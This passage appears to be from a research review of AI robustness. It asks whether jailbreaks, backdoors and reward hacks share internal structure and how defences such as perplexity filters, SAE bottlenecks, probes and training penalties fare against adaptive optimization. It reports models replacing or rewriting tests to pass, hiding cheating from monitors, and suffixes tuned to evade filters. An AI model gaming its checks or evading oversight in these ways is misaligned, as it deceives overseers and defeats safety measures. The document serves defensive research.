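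Even so, a few dozen features is a small number compared with the variety of harmful requests. One explanation is that safety training teaches the model a fairly general way to refuse, which every jailbreak has to get past. Optimized, hand-written and accidental failures would then share structure because they all defeat the same safeguard. Haiku's hallucinations also fit this explanation. The model learned in fine-tuning to say that it can't answer, and the Karpathy error occurred when other features suppressed that response.

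If this explanation is right, the structure should be missing before safety training. But Gao and colleagues found that the neurons they identified already predicted hallucinations in base models, which haven't yet been trained as assistants. Das and colleagues distinguish Gemma-2-2B from its instruction-tuned version, so they also appear to have used a base model for their main experiments. If so, the features they found come from what the model learned about harmful subjects, and safety training can't explain where those features are.

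Safety training can explain why many jailbreaks end the same way, with the model failing to refuse. But it can't be the general reason failures are structured, because addition errors and attacks on the adding network also have structure, and neither involves a safeguard.

### One search, one kind of attack

The structure might also come from the search. GCG generates every suffix with the same algorithm and the same objective, which is to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. The suffixes might resemble each other for that reason, and the model might have many other weaknesses that GCG rarely finds.

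A language model trained through reinforcement learning to write attacks can also repeat itself, because each success makes similar attacks more likely, just as it does for reward hacks. Suppose a target has ten equally serious weaknesses, but the attacker finds one early and uses it in nearly all of its attacks. The target's weaknesses would then look much more concentrated than they are. A second attacker that started differently might settle on another weakness, so pooling attacks from many independent runs gives a better estimate of how concentrated the weaknesses are than collecting more attacks from a single run.

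In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch and colleagues (2024) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods and trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether an attempt would succeed. The probes were accurate on the kinds of attack they were trained on but didn't transfer well to other kinds. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks rely on different mechanisms rather than one universal direction.

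A probe might also fail to transfer because it has learned the style of one family of attacks. For example, it could recognize well-written role-play prompts without detecting the part that stops the model from refusing. This makes Kirch and colleagues' interventions useful additional evidence. Changing activations using non-linear probes, which can represent more than one direction, had larger and more reliable effects than using linear probes. Whatever the cause, attacks in one family can resemble each other without resembling attacks in other families.

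The search itself may still have some effect, since GCG suffixes dominated attention more than hand-written attacks in the same position did. But failures can also be very similar without any search over inputs, as with backdoors.

### Backdoors and suffixes

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants by adding examples to a model's training data. The model behaves normally until a prompt contains a trigger, which might be a particular word or a style of writing. The attacker chooses the trigger in advance, and training on those examples creates the failure.

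Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, compared backdoors that made models answer harmful requests. For a trigger t and a set of prompts x, they averaged the change that the trigger caused in the activations at each layer:

change(t) = average of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

They then calculated the cosine between the changes for two triggers. In the middle and later layers, it was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as the styles of the Bible and Shakespeare. For triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a sentence structure, it reached 0.6 to 0.8.

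Two triggers might cause similar changes only because they lead to similar answers. To check this, Iwahana and colleagues compared two backdoor triggers with a GCG suffix on 16 examples where all three produced answers with closely matching meanings. The changes caused by the two triggers still resembled each other more than either resembled those caused by the suffix, especially in the middle and later layers. The two triggers' changes also remained similar in the four examples where their answers clearly differed.

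A low cosine between the suffix and the backdoors doesn't rule out a shared cause, as the perpendicular attacks on a linear classifier showed. We might expect a closer match if every jailbreak only switched off the same refusal mechanism, but GCG suffixes contain a lot of strange text, so they probably change much in the activations besides refusal.

The comparison also favored the two backdoors, because Iwahana and colleagues planted them together, in the same model, with the same training method. They didn't compare GCG suffixes with each other, so their experiment doesn't show whether suffixes are more or less alike than backdoors. It does show that failures with nearly the same output can have different effects inside the model.

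Their defence gives stronger evidence that backdoors share a mechanism. They planted a second backdoor with a trigger they knew, then trained the model to refuse harmful requests containing that trigger. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B still failed to refuse prompts containing the original trigger, which the defence never used.

| Original trigger | No defence | Ordinary training to refuse | Removing the known backdoor |
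|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

Removing one backdoor also disabled the others, far more effectively than training on refusals without a trigger. But removing a known backdoor that made the model insult the user barely affected the jailbreak backdoor. The shared structure depends on the behaviour the attacker trained into the model, so there may be no general backdoor mechanism.

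### Traces of narrow training

Training on a narrow set of examples could produce structure whether or not those examples are failures. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied 33 models that had learned something specific, such as false facts about baking cakes, risky financial advice or a fondness for cats. They ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text, then averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens.

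These averages contained readable information about the training. When Minder and colleagues translated them into words, the averages from a model trained on baking yielded words related to cooking. Adding the differences to the activations while the model wrote made its output resemble the training data. Using these results and up to five test prompts, GPT-5 identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. Without the results, it succeeded for 39%, even with 50 test prompts.

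Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by moving all its activations towards cakes, whatever the text is about. They tested this by resetting the shifted direction to its value in the original model. The fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their training data, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text.

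Mixing in ordinary text should discourage a constant shift, because moving every activation towards cakes makes predictions worse on everything else. For models trained on 40,000 documents of false facts, adding 4,000 ordinary documents made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of both, GPT-5's descriptions no longer scored above the grade for naming the broad topic. Some models also learned the false facts less well from the mixture, which may explain part of the reduction. Broad training to produce a chat model left few or no traces.

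Some evidence about reward hacking comes from similarly narrow training. Traces of this kind could partly explain why Wilhelm and colleagues' detectors worked. This objection applies less to the LeetCode experiments, because the shortcut score didn't rise in models trained without access to the tests, even though their training was equally narrow.

Narrow training can't explain the similarities between GCG suffixes, because finding a suffix doesn't change the model's weights. It also doesn't explain why backdoors remain similar after mixed training. Iwahana and colleagues trained their models on 20,000 ordinary instructions, examples of safe refusals, and only 200 examples of each backdoor. Mixing therefore seems to remove a shift that is always present, but a model can keep a response that appears only with a trigger. A reward hack may work the same way if the model uses it only when a loophole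 is available. To find it, researchers would then have to compare activations on tasks that contain the loophole, because unrelated text might show no trace of it.

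## Are optimized failures easier to defend against than natural ones?

Natural failures can be as structured as optimized ones, so structure alone won't make optimized failures easier to defend against. A defender may want to detect a failure, block it or remove its cause, and each task depends on a different kind of structure.

Concentration helps detection most, because a detector can use any sign that many failures share, whether or not it is related to their cause. For example, a filter could catch adversarial suffixes because they are gibberish, even if nobody knew why gibberish stops a model from refusing.

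Blocking prevents the bad output but leaves the weakness in the model. Knowing where the failure occurs helps with blocking, provided that ordinary answers don't depend on the same part of the model. Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked suffixes by weakening a few attention connections, and Scherbakov and colleagues did it by pushing activations back along concept directions.

Removing the cause of a failure also requires legibility, because the defender has to know what else that part of the network does. Even then, the defender may not be able to remove it. Researchers completely understand the frequencies in the adding network, but the network can't add without them. Sometimes the cause is outside the network. Penalizing the shortcut direction made the LeetCode hacks rarer, but a read-only test file would have removed the loophole.

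### Text that nobody would write

GCG suffixes are easy to recognize because their tokens almost never occur together in ordinary text. Perplexity measures this. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives the standard formula for a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(wᵢ | earlier tokens))

Here P is the probability that a language model assigns to each token wᵢ. A 20-token request whose tokens each have a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. If an attacker adds a 20-token suffix whose tokens each have a probability of 1/10,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt rises to √(20 × 10,000), or about 447. If the attacker also puts 380 tokens of ordinary text before the suffix, again with a probability of 1/20 each, the prompt's perplexity falls to about 27. A filter that checks short windows would still find a stretch with a perplexity of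 10,000.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds of filter on five chat models. Each filter's threshold was the highest perplexity found in a set of harmful requests without suffixes. The whole-prompt filter caught at least 99% of the GCG prompts, and the windowed filter caught all of them. But the filters also flagged 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions, which is too many for a chatbot that rejects every flagged prompt.

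Jain and colleagues then added perplexity to GCG's objective. With a weight of 10% on perplexity, the suffixes nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. The suffixes also worked about as well as no suffix. Shortening them from 20 tokens to 10 helped the attacker somewhat. Jain and colleagues suspected that the filter worked because the available text optimizers were weak.

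Later attacks support that suspicion. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter built from counts of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of text. The filter checks windows of eight tokens and lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. Ordinary GCG almost never succeeded against it, and neither did PRS, which combines a fixed template with a suffix found by random search.

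Boreiko and colleagues then changed the attacks to accept only token swaps that passed the filter. Averaged over ten models, GCG's success rate was 24% with the filter and 28% without it, while PRS's was 82% with it and 89% without. The filter had little effect on three attacks designed to produce fluent text, but those succeeded on only 10 to 22% of requests even without it. A stricter threshold, which rejects 5% of ordinary text, kept PRS's success rate on Llama-2-7B to about 25%. Even the lenient threshold rejected 29% of the test requests in German and 69% in Finnish, because the counts came mainly from English.

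*SoK* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak defences, tested a wider range of attacks on Llama-3-8B. Its whole-prompt perplexity filter let through 62% of GCG prompts and every prompt from the other attacks. It caught far fewer GCG prompts than Jain and colleagues' filter, perhaps because a single unusual request in the reference set can raise the threshold. The table gives attack success rates for four of the attacks.

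| Defence | GCG | Hand-written prompts | LLM-Fuzzer | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 7.8% | 49% | 91% |
| Perplexity filter | 10% | 7.8% | 48% | 96% |
| SmoothLLM | 2% | 11.5% | 50% | 85% |
| WildGuard, reading the prompt | 2% | 0.4% | 0% | 96% |
| GuardReasoner, reading the prompt | 0% | 0% | 1% | 92% |

SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes 10% of the characters in each, and takes a vote among the model's answers. It stopped most GCG attacks but was not very effective against any other kind in the table. WildGuard and GuardReasoner are language models trained to judge whether a prompt is harmful. They stopped hand-written prompts at least as well as GCG suffixes, probably because both kinds of attack usually leave the harmful request readable.

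LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming are also automated searches, but they use language models to write fluent text, and X-Teaming spreads its attack over several turns of conversation. So optimization produced both the easiest attack to block and the hardest. GCG's suffixes stand out because the search did not require them to be readable, and an attacker can add that requirement. However, the comparison favours X-Teaming because it adapted its prompts to each defence, while the GCG suffixes were optimized against the undefended model.

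A perplexity filter can't catch natural failures because their inputs are ordinary. Defenders have to look at the output or the activations instead, as Sun and colleagues did with their probes for addition errors.

### Passing activations through an SAE

Saiyed and colleagues' defence doesn't depend on recognizing an attack. While the model runs, they replace the activation h at one middle layer with its SAE reconstruction:

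ĥ = D(E(h))

E is the SAE's encoder and D is its decoder. The remaining layers receive only what the decoder reconstructs from the active features. The model's weights don't change. Gradients still pass through the SAE, so an attacker can run an adaptive attack, meaning one optimized with the defence in place.

Saiyed and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps against six models of 2 to 70 billion weights, using about 218 harmful requests for each. The median success rate was 55% against the undefended models and 19% for adaptive attacks on the defended ones. For BEAST, which searches without gradients, the median fell from 19% to 10%. The table shows the GCG results for each model, which have slightly different medians of 53% and 20%.

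| Model | No suffix, no SAE | No suffix, SAE | Ordinary GCG, no SAE | Ordinary GCG, SAE | Adaptive GCG, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13.8% | 8.3% | 53.2% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.6% | 1.8% | 77.3% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 52.8% | 33.5% | 74.8% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8% | 26.1% | 49.5% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.6% | 10.1% | 43.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
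| Mistral-7B | 48.6% | 16.1% | 53.2% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

The SAE also reduced harmful answers to requests with no suffix, from 30.9% to 16.0% overall. A GCG suffix added about 29 percentage points to the success rate without the SAE, while an adaptive suffix added about 7 with it. The defence therefore weakens optimized suffixes, but a good part of the total drop occurs even without a suffix.

On both Llama models, adaptive suffixes succeeded less often than no suffix. The low success rates for these models show that the search failed, but they don't establish that no good suffix exists. If the attacker uses an adaptive suffix or none, whichever works better on each model, the median success rate against the SAE is 25%.

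With the SAE, the average cosine between gradients at successive steps in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.50 to 0.80, so the search moved in a more consistent direction. Yet it found a less effective suffix, at least within 500 steps, ending with a loss 31% higher. Saiyed and colleagues argue that the SAE acts as a bottleneck that leaves the attacker fewer useful directions.

They also varied the number of active features, using suffixes found on the undefended model. In Gemma-2-9B, 0.9% of these attacks worked when the SAE used about 11 features at a time. The rate rose to 14.4% with 68 features and 21.2% with 310. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose less, from 0.5% to 2.3%.

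The choice of layer mattered more. In Gemma-2-9B, the same kind of attack succeeded 0.9% of the time with an SAE at layer 5, 13.9% at layer 20 and 51.4% at layer 35. In Qwen2.5-7B, an SAE at layer 7 stopped every attack, while one at layer 23 had no effect. Saiyed and colleagues recommend the middle layers because early SAEs can disturb the model's normal behaviour. This matters because a model too damaged to write coherently would also resist jailbreaks. But they judged the disturbance by the model's answers to harmful requests without suffixes, which doesn't show whether it still does ordinary work well.

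Saiyed and colleagues tested whether a longer search could beat the SAE defence by comparing suffixes from 500 and 1,500 steps on 50 requests. Suffixes from the longer search, which ran on the undefended models, did no better against the SAE. Their success rate fell from 10% to 4% in Gemma-2-9B and stayed at 34% in Llama-3.1-8B. Saiyed and colleagues conclude that longer optimization doesn't easily overcome the SAE.

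But an attacker who knew about the SAE would search with it in place. Suffixes from that kind of search succeeded against the undefended Llama 24% of the time after 500 steps and 64% after 1,500. The extra steps were still improving the suffixes, so the important test is how well those suffixes work against the SAE.

### Fragile suffixes and ready-made prompts

The SAE had a weaker effect on 1,500 ready-made jailbreak prompts from three data sets, and the result depended on the judge. The average success rate fell from 44.8% to 41.4% when judged by WildGuard, and from 23.2% to 16.0% when judged by the classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The confidence intervals overlapped in both cases. Under a simple check for refusal phrases, the rate did not improve, staying at 96 to 97%.

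These results don't clearly show that optimized failures are easier to block, because the drop in success didn't simply increase with the amount of optimization. In relative terms, success fell by 8% or 31% for the ready-made prompts and by about 65% for adaptive GCG, but harmful answers to plain requests, which nobody had optimized, fell by 48%. The ready-made prompts also covered different requests, so the comparison mixes the effect of the attack with the effect of the subject.

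I'd expect fragility to explain more of the difference than structure does.

GCG keeps a token because it helps with one model's exact activations, so almost any disturbance might undo the effect, whereas a jailbreak written as a story keeps its meaning when disturbed. When the SAE was added, suffixes found without it worked on 17.5% of requests, hardly more than the 16.0% for no suffix. SmoothLLM's random character changes had a similarly selective effect. Saiyed and colleagues also cite a defence that adds random noise to each token's representation, which cut GCG's success on the chat model Vicuna from 94% to 0%.

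If fragility is the explanation, noise as large as the SAE's reconstruction error should block suffixes about as well as the SAE does, even though noise carries no information about features. A partly random SAE, like those Korznikov and colleagues built, would be another useful control.

### Defending the spot where an attack shows up

A defender who has located a failure doesn't always know where to act. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that classify text, for example by labelling film reviews as positive or negative. These models predict the label from the last token's activation at the last layer. The attacker appends ten tokens to the review.

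Replacing that last activation with the one from the clean review always restores the original label, so activation patching would locate every failure there. But a defence placed only at that activation didn't work.

The defence is a small module that edits activations while the rest of the model stays fixed:

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R contains r perpendicular directions, and Rh gives the activation's coordinates along them. The module replaces those coordinates with new values, Wh + b, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. In each round of training, an inner search perturbs the model's activations to cause errors, and the module learns to restore the correct label.

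He and colleagues varied the module's position in Pythia-1.4B. At layer 12, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the module protected only the last token, and 26% of the time when it protected the last 20. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed the same. Moving the module to a late layer made it much less effective, as with the SAEs.

A proof in the paper explains why one token isn't enough. In the next layer, attention carries the attack from the unprotected tokens back into the last one. If the attack has changed the activation of token t by Δₜ, and the attention weight on that token is αₜ, the change that reaches the last token is roughly

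Σ αₜ·V·Δₜ

where the matrix V converts activations into the information that attention passes on. Suppose nine unprotected tokens each have an attention weight of 5%, and the attack shifts the information from each by 1 unit in the same direction. The last token then shifts by 0.45 units, even if the module had just restored it perfectly. Correcting 90% of the change at all nine tokens would reduce this to 0.045.

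The last layer can be the hardest place to repair an attack's damage, even though activation patching works best there. No later attention can bring the attack back, but the damage has already reached the activation that determines the label. A researcher doing patching can replace that activation with the clean one from another run, whereas a defender has only the attacked activation and must work out what it should have been.

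The repair also needed many directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, GCG succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, 94% with 4 directions (r = 4), 87% with 16, 56% with 32 and 15% with 64. A smaller module might have been enough if all suffixes pushed activations along the same few directions. But the inner search could perturb activations in any direction, so the module may have needed the extra capacity for changes that real suffixes never cause.

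He and colleagues also compared GCG with a much cruder attack that tries up to 500 random sets of ten tokens and stops when one changes the label.

| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, defended | Random tokens, no defence | Random tokens, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 15% | 93% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99% | 26% | 98% | 38% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 33% | 73% | 14% |

The defence stopped the random attack more often than GCG in two of the models but less often in Qwen. He et al. suggest that random suffixes exploited a bias in Qwen towards calling negative reviews positive, which GCG didn't fully expose. Training against one kind of search can therefore miss a weakness that a cruder search finds. Both attacks were fairly light, since GCG ran for only ten rounds. None of the models had to write answers as a chatbot does.

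### Attacks and ordinary variation

Image classifiers allow a more direct comparison with natural failures, because researchers can train a model to resist attacks and then test it on unaltered images. Many natural failures come from distribution shift, where the images differ from those used in training. *Measuring Robustness* is the best-known early comparison.

 

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to synthetic image changes, including attacks, rarely carried over to natural shifts. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) cited evidence that adversarial training can make classifiers worse on some shifted data sets.

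*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) offers an explanation. Suppose a classifier must tell water birds from land birds, and most water birds in the training photographs appear on water. It can use the bird, which always gives the right answer, or the background, which usually does. Adversarial training weakens both clues, and the effect on natural robustness depends on which one it weakens more.

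Suppose that in a typical photograph the bird contributes a signal of 2 and the background a signal of 1, with equal noise in both. The classifier gives them weights of 2 and 0.5, because the background is sometimes misleading. An attack that can change each signal by up to 0.5 reduces the bird's signal to 1.5 and the background's to 0.5. The bird's signal is now three times as strong as the background's instead of twice as strong, so a model trained on such images should rely more on the bird.

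Suppose instead that the attack's total length is limited to 0.71, the overall size of the first attack. It then changes each signal in proportion to its weight, which leaves about 1.31 for the bird and 0.83 for the background. The bird is only 1.6 times as strong, so training favours the background. The first kind of attack can also do harm. If the signals had started at 1 for the bird and 2 for the background, it would have left 0.5 and 1.5, making the background three times as strong as the bird.

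Wang and colleagues proved results of this kind for a linear classifier and confirmed them on synthetic data. When the misleading clue was only moderately reliable in the training data, training on attacks that could change each feature only by a limited amount improved robustness to shift under a broad range of conditions. When the clue was highly reliable, this training helped only if the correct clue was easy to learn. This could explain why experiments disagree. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025), for example, found a benefit.

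Another approach is to search for failures among realistic changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trains a generative model to imitate a type of natural variation, then trains the classifier on the variations it handles worst. This improved robustness to natural conditions, including conditions more severe than those in the training data, and the generative models could be reused on new data sets. Optimization can help defend against natural failures if the search covers the changes that occur naturally.

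One remedy may also work against several kinds of natural failure. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 26 methods on 168 combinations of training and test data, using more than 100,000 models. Models that coped better with one kind of shift tended to cope better with others. Simple changes to the training images, chosen by rules of thumb, gave the best results overall. This didn't require anyone to locate a failure inside the network, and the shifts, unlike an attacker, didn't change in response to the defence.

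## Does a failure stay put when the defence is optimized against too?

Attackers can search again once a defence is in place, and a model in training keeps adapting to any penalty in its reward. Researchers build a defence around the failures that optimization has revealed, and the next round of optimization acts on the model and the defence together. A defence that stops every known failure hasn't yet been tested against that next round. The longer searches used to evaluate the SAE defence didn't test this either, because they ran on undefended models.

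Suppose developers penalize the LeetCode models whenever a detector catches them rewriting their tests. The models might go back to solving the problems, so the failure disappears. They might return memorized answers to the test cases, which moves the failure to another mechanism. Or they might keep rewriting the tests but switch to code the detector doesn't recognize, so the failure stays but is harder to see.

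The detector reports fewer hacks in all three cases, so researchers need other measurements to tell them apart.

| Outcome | Flags from the detector used in training | Failures found by an independent check | Effect of removing the original mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappears | Fall | Fall | No failures left to stop |
| Moves | Fall | Continue | Failures continue |
| Harder to see | Fall | Continue | Failures stop |

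Hidden tests can be the independent check for code. Filling in the last column requires a causal experiment, such as ablation, which few studies of training against a detector include.

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, worked out when a penalty should favour hiding. He assumed that a successful cheat earns 1 point unless a monitor catches it. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, any cheating takes 0.05 points of effort, and concealment takes another 0.1. Open cheating then earns 0.05 points on average, and concealed cheating earns 0.55. On a task that the model can't solve, honest work earns nothing, so concealed cheating beats it unless the monitor catches more than 85% of concealed cheating. On a task that the model can solve with 0.3 points of effort, honest work earns 0.7 and beats both kinds of cheating.

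Hochberg suggests comparing the training monitor with a second monitor not used in training. If 20% of attempts contain concealed cheating, a training monitor that catches 30% of it flags 6% of attempts, and a second monitor that catches 80% flags 16%. If the cheating has stopped, both flag none. The comparison fails if both monitors miss the same cheating, and different false alarm rates can produce a gap even without cheating.

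He also reanalysed 266 published training runs in which coding models received penalties from deception probes. In 119 of them, the final model had a low probe score, but 75 of those models still passed the visible test much more often than the full set of tests. The largest gaps between the two pass rates became rarer as the penalty grew, from 72% of runs with no penalty to 14% of runs with the strongest penalty. So the penalties seem to have helped overall, but a low probe score was poor evidence that any particular model was honest.

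### Penalties, screening and prompts

A benchmark published in December 2025 compared several defences while the model could still adapt to them. Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO for 200 steps on medium and hard LeetCode problems, earning 3 points for a correct solution and 0.5 for correct formatting. The grader called a function named run_tests, which the model could replace by defining its own version. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not the loophole.

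Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. When trained without a defence, it found the loophole after 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, 79% of its answers to test problems were hacks, meaning they passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones. Another 14% replaced the tests even though their solutions were correct.

The researchers tried two ways of using a monitor. A penalty lowers the reward of a flagged answer, while screening leaves the answer out of the update, so the model isn't directly trained on it. They combined each method with four monitors:

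- the real tests, known as ground truth
- ground truth with errors added on purpose
- a linear probe on activations
- another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as a judge

With perfect ground truth, hacking stayed at about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. Both models also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole, though the researchers couldn't establish why. Screening removed the hacks but kept correct answers that also replaced the tests. Replacing the tests kept becoming more common, which may explain why hacking slowly increased too.

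The penalty was less reliable when ground truth was only 90% accurate. Hacking averaged 15% over three runs, because one run learned to hack. In that run, a caught hack lost its 3 points and kept 0.5, the same as an honest failure, while a missed hack earned 3.5. With 10% of hacks missed, the average was

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

A hack therefore scored higher on average than an honest failure, and would with any monitor that missed even a few hacks. With a penalty of 4 points, a caught hack would get −0.5 and the average for hacks would fall to −0.1. Hacking would then score lower on average than failing, as long as the monitor caught more than 75% of hacks. But a larger penalty also does more damage when the monitor flags an honest answer.

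*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) found a similar effect of penalty size in a LeetCode environment graded the same way. Even when stronger tests checked every passing answer, a smaller penalty left hacking rates of 1% to 21% in three runs. A larger penalty ended hacking in all three and cut attempts to replace the tests to 0.12% or less.

In the benchmark, the probe classified only 80% of answers correctly during training, yet none of the three runs that used it as a penalty learned to hack. The researchers wondered whether it detected something that comes before a hack. Another possibility is that most of its errors were false alarms. Accuracy counts false alarms and missed hacks equally, but hacking raises the model's reward only when the probe misses it.

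The judge's accuracy was about 50% during training, but it caught roughly 85 to 95% of hacks. Using it as a penalty still gave some protection, though the model learned much less about solving problems. When the researchers used the same monitors for screening, one run with the probe and two of the three with the judge ended in hacking.

They also tried inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable and then removes that instruction for testing. The model is meant to associate the hack with the instruction and behave normally without it. In some runs the model hacked little at test time, while in others it learned the hack almost completely. The prompt that best prevented hacking also reduced coding performance the most.

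Averages hide much of this variation because most runs either avoided hacking or ended with a hack rate of 40 to 60%. Across all the monitors, the hack rate rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. With three runs per setting, one unlucky run can change which of two methods ranks higher.

In the runs that ended in hacking, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points. The researchers saw possible signs of evasion, including much longer answers in one run, which were harder for the judge to classify. But accuracy can fall even if the model isn't evading the monitor. If a monitor correctly classifies 95% of honest answers and 80% of hacks, its accuracy drops from 95% towards 80% as hacks replace honest answers. The share of hacks the monitor misses would be more informative.

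### One detector holds and another fails

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that a failure can mostly disappear. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with a prompt that counted printing the expected outputs as success. Without a penalty, 82 to 91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. They then added a penalty by subtracting λ times a detector's score from the reward. The detector read the model's activations as it wrote code.

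With λ at 2 or 10, cheats fell to between 1% and 5% of passing solutions. Honest passes rose from 5–8% of all attempts to 27–32%, so the model hadn't just stopped passing tests. The detector remained accurate on the trained model's code. With λ at 0.5, however, a fully detected cheat still earned 0.5 points while an honest failure earned 0, and in one set-up cheats stayed at 81% of passing solutions.

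Jiang and colleagues tried the same strong penalty with a detector based on word frequencies. After 240 steps, the detector's AUC on the model's passing solutions had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, so it usually rated cheats as less suspicious than honest code. Cheats made up 46% of passing solutions in training, and the activation detector, which had played no part in this run, caught 96% of them. The failure remained but was harder to see, and a second monitor revealed it, as Hochberg's comparison requires.

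*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* found that training against a monitor can also teach a model to hide its misbehaviour from anyone reading its written reasoning, while its activations still carry information about it. But reading activations instead of text doesn't make a detector safe from optimization. Jiang and colleagues trained for at most 360 steps, and they acknowledge that a stronger model, or one trained for longer, might evade their detector.

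### A hack that moves

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a failure moving. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model had to return a test function with its solution, so it could cheat in three ways: replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the check that each number appears once, or swapping the problem for an easier one. A simple monitor caught only the replaced tests.

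Without a defence, the model replaced the test in most of its answers. When Ward and colleagues penalized this, the model completely stopped doing it but began removing the number check in about 26% of answers. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who saw only the monitor's results might have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

The failures remained concentrated, with one hack dominating before the penalty and another afterwards. The starting rates may explain why the model settled on that replacement. Before reinforcement learning, the model removed the check in 1.6% of answers and swapped the problem in 0.8%. Both hacks earned full reward, so training had more examples of removing the check to reinforce.

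Ward and colleagues then used the same limited monitor to control which parts of the model learned from each answer, leaving the reward unchanged. They added two sets of neurons to the model. Flagged answers updated only one set, while the others updated both. After training, they deleted the set that had learned from the flagged answers. Hacking fell from as much as 38% of answers to almost none, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When they updated both sets on every answer and then deleted one, the model still hacked about 22% of the time.

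The hacks that the monitor couldn't detect never became common during this training. The model could already earn full reward by replacing the test, so it had little to gain from another hack. With this method, researchers choose in advance where the network will store the cause of a failure, so they don't have to search for it after training. The method can still fail if what the model learns from detected hacks doesn't apply to undetected ones. Ward and colleagues also chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail, so their results don't show how often a penalty moves a hack in practice.

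Developers can avoid some of this by repairing the environment. In Hochberg's model, once cheating earns nothing, detected or not, concealing it has no advantage. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), developers ran an agent that searched their coding environments for exploits, closed the ones it found, and repeated the search until it found no more. But a repair has to address the exploit's mechanism. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes simulated regulations in which repeated patches covered the visible form of an exploit, and later versions of the exploit satisfied the new wording while keeping the same structure.

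### When a probe becomes the reward

In the penalty experiments, the model still had to pass some test. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) removed that requirement in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project. They first trained the model Qwen2.5-0.5B to play Countdown, using a program that checked its answers. A linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning then predicted, with an AUC of 0.98, whether its answer would be correct.

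The probe was useful as long as the model wasn't trained on its score. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. But when Yeung and Ramaswamy used the probe's score as the only reward, the score rose to about 0.99 while accuracy fell. The share of problems solved with the first answer dropped from 55% to 24% in a run that started from the trained model, and from 29% to 7% in one that started from an earlier version.

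The probe had learned partly from style. In its training examples, correct answers tended to come with orderly reasoning and phrases such as "step by step". Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven such markers in each answer. In the second run, the share of answers with at least three markers rose from 15% to 100%, and the correlation between markers and correctness fell from 0.32 to 0.03. For one problem with a target of 25, the model wrote an orderly explanation but gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

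So the probe was highly accurate only on the kind of text it was trained on. Wrong answers in a convincing style were rare in that text, and training the model against the probe made them common. Reward models that favour long answers fail in the same way, even though their input is text and the probe's was activations.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also report that the probe's direction gained some causal influence. Before this training, pushing activations along that direction affected accuracy no more than pushing them in a random direction. Afterwards, pushing along it raised accuracy by 8 percentage points relative to a random push, while pushing along another direction related to correctness had no such effect. This is weak evidence, because they tested only about 100 pieces of reasoning and doubling the size of the push reversed the result.

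The collapse itself is much clearer, but Yeung and Ramaswamy observed it only in the model with 0.5 billion weights. In the model with 1.5 billion, the probe again worked well for detecting correctness and choosing answers, but they didn't use it as a reward.

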